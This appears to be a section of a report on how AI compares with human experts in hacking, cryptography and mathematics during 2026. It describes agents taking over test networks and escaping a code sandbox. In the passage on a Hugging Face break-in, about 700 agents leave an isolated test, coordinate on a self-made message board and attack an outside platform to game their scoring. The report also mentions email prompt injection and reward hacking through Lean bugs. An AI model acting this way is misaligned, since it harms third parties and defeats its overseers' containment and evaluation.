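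Most of the evidence on how AI compares with teams comes from students. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, which no human team managed. The system was an ensemble of models, one of which needed nine submissions to solve the hardest problem. The Bun and GitHub rewrites suggest that one engineer with AI can now do some jobs faster than a professional team without it. They don't show that AI alone can beat a good team, especially one that is allowed to use AI too.

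A few algorithms found by AI, such as AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, meet the highest standard, which is to outdo a whole field. The problems are small enough to state exactly, and their solutions are easy to check. A working operating system or a bank's payment system also represents decades of work by thousands of people, but nobody has shown that AI can design a better one from scratch.

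## Hacking: finding and using software flaws

Breaking into a computer network takes several kinds of work, and AI is much better at some of them than at others. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, and an exploit is a working method for taking advantage of it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had no chance to fix it.

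### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually starts by learning which computers are on the target's network and what software they run. The intruder then looks for a flaw, such as a programming mistake or a weak password, and tries to find a way to use it. This last step often fails. The security company Irregular points out in *FrontierCyber* that the faulty code may never run on that system, or that nothing an outsider sends may reach it.

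A working exploit often gives an intruder only limited rights on one computer. From there, the intruder looks for passwords, gains more rights and moves to other machines, until they reach the data they came for or control the whole network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, divides this sequence into seven stages.

Most hacking gives quick, clear feedback, such as whether a password works or an exploit opens a protected file. Designers of security tests hide a piece of text, called a flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. During training, a simple program can then check whether the AI has found the flag.

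Avoiding detection is harder to practise than breaking in, because an intruder may not notice setting off an alarm, and a practice copy of the target does not include the people who guard the real one. If AI improves fastest where feedback is clear, it should be better at breaking in than at staying hidden.

### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets AI agents attack them. In one, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus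 4.6, averaged 16.

A small gain in reliability makes a big difference over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96% of the time would finish about 3 runs in 10, and one that did so 98% of the time would finish about 6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. It also took over a second network, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to do.

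The Last Ones was an easy target because it had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker can keep trying on such a network, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a guarded network, the first failure might alert the defenders.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed.

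| Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove perfect reliability, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed all twelve times about 5% of the time.

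AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public from using these models for hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, but AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter hacking tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. The tasks were therefore too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

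### Ten professionals and a live network

The best direct comparison with people comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI systems the same task. The strongest AI system was the team's own ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents and a separate checker tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

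The study scored each valid finding by how hard it was to detect (D), how hard it was to exploit (E) and how severe it was (W, from 1 to 8):

score = D + E + W, if the participant exploited the flaw

score = D − 0.2E + W, if the participant only confirmed that it was there

A critical flaw with D = 4, E = 5 and W = 8 would therefore earn 17 points with a working exploit and 11 without one. These were the top four totals, plus a second version of ARTEMIS that used only OpenAI's GPT-5:

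| Participant | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, because it also came second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. The professional who beat it had studied the network's public side before the official start.

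The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, far more than ARTEMIS. Most were found by only one or two people, so a varied team had a big advantage over any individual. Running ten copies of ARTEMIS might narrow the gap, but not by much if they all missed the same flaws.

The weaker version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, but did better than only half of the people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

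Two of ARTEMIS's 11 submissions were false alarms, while most of the professionals had none. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found by using one. But it broke into an old server that every human gave up on because their web browsers refused to open its page. When the team gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It seems to have had the technical skill to exploit these flaws, but not to have identified where to look without help.

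The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had at most 10 hours for a job that usually takes one to two weeks, and they were not chosen as the world's best hackers. The study shows that AI models from 2025 could compete with good professionals on a network that was not actively defended. The best models of December 2026 would probably do better.

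### Real products without planted flaws

Simulated networks contain only what their designers put there. Irregular's FrontierCyber instead tests models on current phones, databases and other real products, with no planted flaws. The model gets a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and has to find its own way in. It proves success by retrieving a hidden flag.

Scores are much lower on this test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. A few months later, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that success on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easiest rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. In the next-easiest group, it rose from 15% to 30%.

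A score of 10% can still represent impressive work, since each success means breaking into a widely used product. GPT-5.6 Sol found a zero-day in a popular database that let a user with read-only access take control of the server. The security company Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced person several days. But no group of people has attempted the whole set of tasks, so nobody knows whether a top hacker would score 5% or 50%.

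In another challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a restricted environment for running code. It found that the environment's developers had merged a bug fix into their public code 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the bug, and the model had a working exploit five hours after the fix was merged. Users received the fix four days later. A skilled person might have built the same exploit, but only if they had been watching that project at the right time.

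The products in FrontierCyber keep their built-in protections, but the test has no defenders who respond to an attack. Irregular lists penalties for setting off alarms as a possible addition. Irregular's separate set of short tasks tests stealth. On those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 91% of attempts to find and exploit flaws, but only 56% of attempts to avoid detection. Irregular also found the model weak at long operations and at quick decisions under time pressure.

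### What an agent adds for a novice

Much of the worry about AI hacking is that it could help people with little skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests by RAND, an American research institute. In the first, novices and more technical users had eight hours to solve hacking challenges. Some had help from the best chatbots of August 2025, but the help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

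RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, using two models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The difference between the two rounds may come from better models, the switch from chatbot to agent, or both. RAND's second round tested the agent rather than a new group of novices, so its conclusion about novices relies on how simple the instructions were. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. The challenges had no active defenders.

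These results compare AI with beginners, not with the best hackers. They show that someone without hacking skills can now get results that technically trained people using a chatbot could not get a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during what was supposed to be a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn software flaws they are given into exploits.

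METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated through a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, involving flaws that nobody could exploit, and looked for other ways to get a passing score, which is a form of reward hacking. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. These numbers are approximate, because METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

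Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats the break-in as evidence of real hacking skill. The AI agents used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Epoch AI says that the details of the attack would have been hard to predict, but that models that could find such vulnerabilities in real products and take over simulated networks were clearly capable of it.

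The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender disagree with this emphasis. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they argue that the hacking incident was essentially a security failure. They think talk of "rogue models" makes a company's product look powerful and shifts responsibility from the company to the product.

They are right that security was poor, because OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart or contain them. Other incidents that summer also required little skill. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. OpenAI is also responsible for what its agents did, however skilled they were.

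But weak security does not fully explain the Hugging Face attack, because finding and combining several unknown flaws takes considerable skill. The wider evidence also does not depend on company publicity, since a government institute built Zero Energy to be hard to break into and two models still took it over. The evidence supports both Epoch AI's view that the models were highly capable and Gebru and Bender's view that OpenAI's security was inadequate. It does not show that the agents were better than the best humans, because a good human team with several days and the same openings might also have succeeded.

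### Has AI passed the best hackers?

The answer varies by stage:

| Stage | Against skilled professionals | Against the best hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying a network | Can follow more leads at once | Probably has the same advantage, but untested |
| Finding a flaw | Beat most of them in the ARTEMIS study | Unclear |
| Making a flaw usable | Very strong on benchmarks | Ahead in at least one case |
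| Moving through a network | Can take over unguarded networks alone | Untested |
| Avoiding defenders | Unreliable in 2026 tests | No evidence of an advantage |

The case in the third row comes from ExploitBench, a test of building exploits that let a malicious website take control of a visitor's browser. Epoch AI reports that Mythos once built an exploit that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on the benchmark, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. That is evidence of superhuman skill at one well-defined part of hacking, where an automatic checker can judge each attempt.

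AI compares less favourably with teams. ARTEMIS found fewer than a fifth as many flaws as ten professionals combined, though a newer model might find many more. Elite teams can also spend months on one target, build their own tools and adapt when defenders respond. None of these tests pitted AI against such a team on a well-guarded network.

The highest standard for judging AI at finding flaws is the combined effort of everyone who has searched the same software. A model that finds a zero-day in a popular database has found a flaw that the database's developers and many outside experts missed. But human researchers also find zero-days in well-studied software, so a single discovery does not show that AI is better than they are. A better test would give AI and leading researchers the same products for the same number of weeks, then count the serious flaws that each side found and the other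 missed.

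## What better hacking does to attackers and defenders

Better hacking doesn't have to favour attackers, because the same AI that can help a thief find flaws in a bank's software can help the bank find and fix them. The effect depends on who finds each flaw first and how quickly users install the fix.

### A simple model

As both sides of a conflict invest more, the advantage can go first to the attacker and later to the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found this in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. They suggest this pattern may help explain the effects of AI where AI mostly scales up abilities that people already have.

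Suppose, for example, that an army has to defend a long border. If each side has a few hundred soldiers, the defender has to leave most of the border unguarded, and the attacker can march through a gap. If each side has a million, the defender can guard every stretch.

Software can work in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find a share x of them. They search independently, so the defender misses a share 1 − x of the flaws that the attacker finds. The number open to attack is

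100 · x · (1 − x)

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each independently find 10% of them, the attacker will find about 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, and falls back to 9 when each finds 90%. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. In the university test described earlier, the best professional found only about a quarter as many flaws as all ten together. At that level, better tools for everyone would favour attackers, though people with more time would have found more.

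The formula assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, the defender has to write a fix and users have to install it. If only a share p of users install fixes, the average number of open flaws per user is

100 · x · (1 − p · x)

| Share of flaws each side finds | All users install fixes | 90% do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
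| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |

In the bottom row, users have 9 open flaws if they install fixes and 90 if they don't, so the average is about 50 when half install them. When half or fewer install fixes, better searching by both sides never helps the average user.

An attacker often needs only one open flaw, so even a few may be too many. If each side finds 90% of the flaws and everyone installs the fixes, a program with 100 flaws will almost certainly still have at least one open. If each side finds 99%, about 37% of such programs would have no open flaws, and at 99.9%, about 90% would have none.

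It also matters who gets the better tools first. If the attacker finds a share a of 100 flaws and the defender finds a share d, the number of open flaws is 100 · a · (1 − d). If the defender finds 90% and the attacker 50%, 5 flaws are open. If those shares are reversed, 45 are open.

New code brings new flaws, so a company that releases software every week has to keep searching for them. Attackers' and defenders' searches may also overlap more than the formula assumes. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first.

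### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies have tried to make sure that defenders search for flaws first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to a strong model, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress in June, Meserole (2026) cited both as evidence that the skills that make AI dangerous in hacking can also strengthen defence. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. The testimony gave no figures for how many flaws the programmes had fixed.

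According to Meserole, defenders can use AI not only to find flaws but also to write and test fixes, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent many memory errors. These errors occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Claude converted Bun to one such language, Rust.

A head start lasts only until attackers get a similar model. They can do this through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Meserole warns that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if its developer releases it openly. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

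### Proving that a flaw is absent

Even the best search for flaws may miss some, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them, leaving attackers none of that kind to find.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude had to fix bugs in some of them first. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work has historically taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

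Each proof covers only the property it states. For one library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor, the proof shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. A program without memory errors can also still give the wrong answer or let in the wrong user. Within these limits, though, proofs can show defenders that a kind of error is absent, which no amount of searching can do, and AI has made them much easier to produce.

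### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand predicted that AI would improve defence "over time" but would also make attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says the timescale for major change is months, not years.

That November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

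Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7 in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but a single flaw in a popular product can also cause a sudden burst of reports. In December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek (2026).

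These attacks fit the last column of the table better than they fit the idea of a superhuman hacker inventing unstoppable attacks. Defenders often knew what to do but had not done it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses.

Cheaper attacks also put more organisations at risk. Meserole expects this to matter most for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers used to ignore because they weren't worth the effort. Suppose a small water company would pay a $20,000 ransom, and one attack in ten succeeds. An attempt is worth $2,000 on average, so paying a hacker $10,000 to try would lose money. But if an AI agent can make the attempt for $200, roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy test network cost, the attack is profitable without the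 agent having to surpass the best hackers.

### From mathematics to code-breaking

Most hacks exploit a mistake in a particular program. A mathematical discovery could do more damage, because even programs without mistakes rely on the same few hard mathematical problems to keep data secret.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping. They use calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest such methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. In elliptic curve cryptography, a computer can quickly add a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, but working out that number from the result should take too long to be practical.

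Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to find a fast solution have failed. For a standard 256-bit curve, the best published general method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 10 trillion years. If somebody found a method that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the same computer would need 18 seconds.

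### The lattice papers

Many people confused two separate sets of results that AI produced in late 2026. Anthropic published the first on 30 November. An internal version of Claude had studied lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice problems are the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, chose them to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if they were large enough.

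One of the four papers presents a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in these standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the results before publication.

The attack matters mainly because of how its cost grows. For a lattice of size n, the number of steps is roughly

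n^(c · log₂ n)

where c depends on other features of the lattice. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, but that does not make the attack practical. At n = 256, the size in both standards, a c of 1 would give 2⁶⁴ steps, while a c of 16 would give 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the weakest versions of the standards. That is vastly more than earlier attacks needed, and those were already out of reach.

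Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none of any kind on lattices with less internal structure. CIRG mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers that build on an OpenAI result in complexity theory, but they are only slightly faster than exponential. CIRG expects researchers to improve the quantum attack soon, but says it is unclear whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily.

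### The weakness in current encryption

The second set of results affects cryptography in use today. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any particular program. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They told the US government and have not published their methods.

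Britain has confirmed part of this account. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named the algorithm. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that it is elliptic curve cryptography. According to the same report, Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the weakness is in one version of the algorithm and that an attacker would not need a quantum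 computer.

Google's response suggests the same thing. From 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if their keys use an elliptic curve called P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The authorities can switch to RSA or a larger curve, P-384, which Google would be unlikely to accept if it thought they were equally weak. But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a private briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

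The public evidence shows a weakness, probably in at least one elliptic curve, but doesn't show how much easier the weakness makes an attack. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) rejects the word "cracked", which some people had used.

If the reports are right, AI found something that cryptographers had missed since elliptic curve cryptography began in the 1980s. It would then have outdone the whole open research community on this problem, although human researchers told the models where to look. Intelligence agencies may also know things they have not published.

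### How long replacement takes

In the model, finding a flaw first helps defenders only if users get the fix. Here the fix is to replace the mathematics, which works only if both ends of a connection support the new method.

Web browsers are well ahead. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually together with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both. ML-KEM keeps traffic secret, while certificates prove that a website is genuine. According to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), about one in four current web certificates depends on a P-256 authority, but nearly all of these will expire before Chrome's deadline. Most website owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal.

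Other systems will take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years replacing their own cryptography but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and has not brought that date forward. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately, ahead of an existing 1 January deadline. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

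New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A message from 2026 that has to stay secret for 20 years will be exposed if an adversary has a copy and learns to break its encryption by 2046, even if the sender upgrades in 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that searching for weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But by announcing their work, the companies also alerted rival code-breakers that there are weaknesses to find, and Chrome's new rule gives them a hint about where to look. If the companies had kept quiet, however, few organisations would have hurried to replace encryption they believed was sound.

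### Who gains in the long run

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their software before anyone else sees it, they usually know how it should work, and they can use proofs to eliminate whole classes of flaws. If programs stopped changing, defenders with good enough AI might eventually find almost every flaw.

But programs do change, and AI now writes new code far faster than people can read it. AI agents are also a new target. Meserole describes the risk of a single agent that can read private data, open untrusted content and send messages. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and the agent might follow them and send out the data. Even perfect software doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

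The balance will probably shift differently for different organisations. A phone maker that searches its code with the best models and updates its phones automatically could become much harder to attack, while a hospital with ten-year-old equipment could become easier to attack, even if it uses some of the same software.

Counting breaches won't settle whether better hacking favours attackers or defenders, because the number also depends on how many people try and how much they can gain. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes a similar point about war, where the number of deaths does not measure whether attack or defence is easier. The Cato Institute notes that scholars have long disagreed about how to measure the balance between the two.

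More useful measures would be how long attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw and how long most users take to install the fix. If attackers go from needing a month to needing a day while users still take three months, attackers gain, however many flaws defenders find. Researchers could also use records of how attackers got in to check whether they mostly used unknown flaws or ones that already had fixes. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates* describes a US government review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which gives researchers a baseline from before AI searches for flaws became widespread.

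Researchers could also estimate x, the share of flaws that a search finds, by having two teams search the same program separately. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%, so its 60 flaws are probably about 60% of a total of 100. The teams would have to use different methods, because two copies of the same model could produce nearly identical lists while missing most of the flaws. If x rises well above one half in widely used software and users install fixes promptly, further progress should favour defenders.

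## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematics has the best automatic checker of any science, so people can accept a proof before anyone understands it. In the last four months of 2026, AI helped settle several questions that had been open for decades and one open since 1859.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that checking one means going down to the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people leave it to a computer.

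Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = k + k and b = m + m, and names k + m as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. It must then show that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m). Each step must use a known rule, such as the rule that numbers can be added in any order, and Lean rejects the proof if a step is missing.

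A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, checks the finished proof. Other parts of Lean can search for steps, and an AI can write the whole proof, but the kernel accepts only a complete chain of valid steps.

Proofs written in Lean can reuse anything in its shared library, Mathlib, which according to Hales contains nearly 300,000 theorems. People used to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones by hand, and a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. AlphaProof had to find its proofs in Lean, but newer models can also translate an argument written in ordinary mathematical language.

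### What people still have to trust

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, lists questions to ask about any Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches what people mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

The first question matters most because the kernel can't check the answer. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone accidentally restricted the theorem to whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1, there would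 be none, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Some statements are so long that such mistakes are hard to spot. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, doubts that checking definitions will always need human judgement, because he sees no reason why models won't be able to do it too.

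Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that it does.

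Kernels can also have bugs, and past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson writes that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use the remaining problems to "prove" something false. That would be reward hacking against one of the strictest checkers available. He saw no sign of it, and noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had.

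### The results of autumn 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, which showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) adds that hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem.

OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), it implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

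Six papers on four-dimensional spheres appeared on 4 December. An OpenAI model had constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. This disproved a major conjecture in topology, and the main result has a Lean proof, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Theoretical computer science, which studies how many steps a computation needs, changed just as fast. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. For n measurements, the standard method takes about n log n steps. On 6 October, OpenAI published algorithms that needed very slightly fewer steps for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. Most experts had thought n log n was the best possible for multiplication. *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (Maier, 2026) reports that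 on 24 November OpenAI proved the Fourier transform can be done in about n√(log n) operations in the standard model, but no fewer. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new formula is smaller by a factor of four or five. However, the formulas leave out constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain on a real computer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

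Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the error is 129. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

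In October, AI had already proved a weaker version, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). Ignoring smaller factors, that allows an error of about 10¹⁴ for n = 10¹⁶, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10⁸.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In Mathlib, the statement is one line long: if zeta(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. As *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) shows, Mathlib's contributors wrote this statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit a particular proof.

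Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note. He had used an unreleased version of Claude. His timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November.

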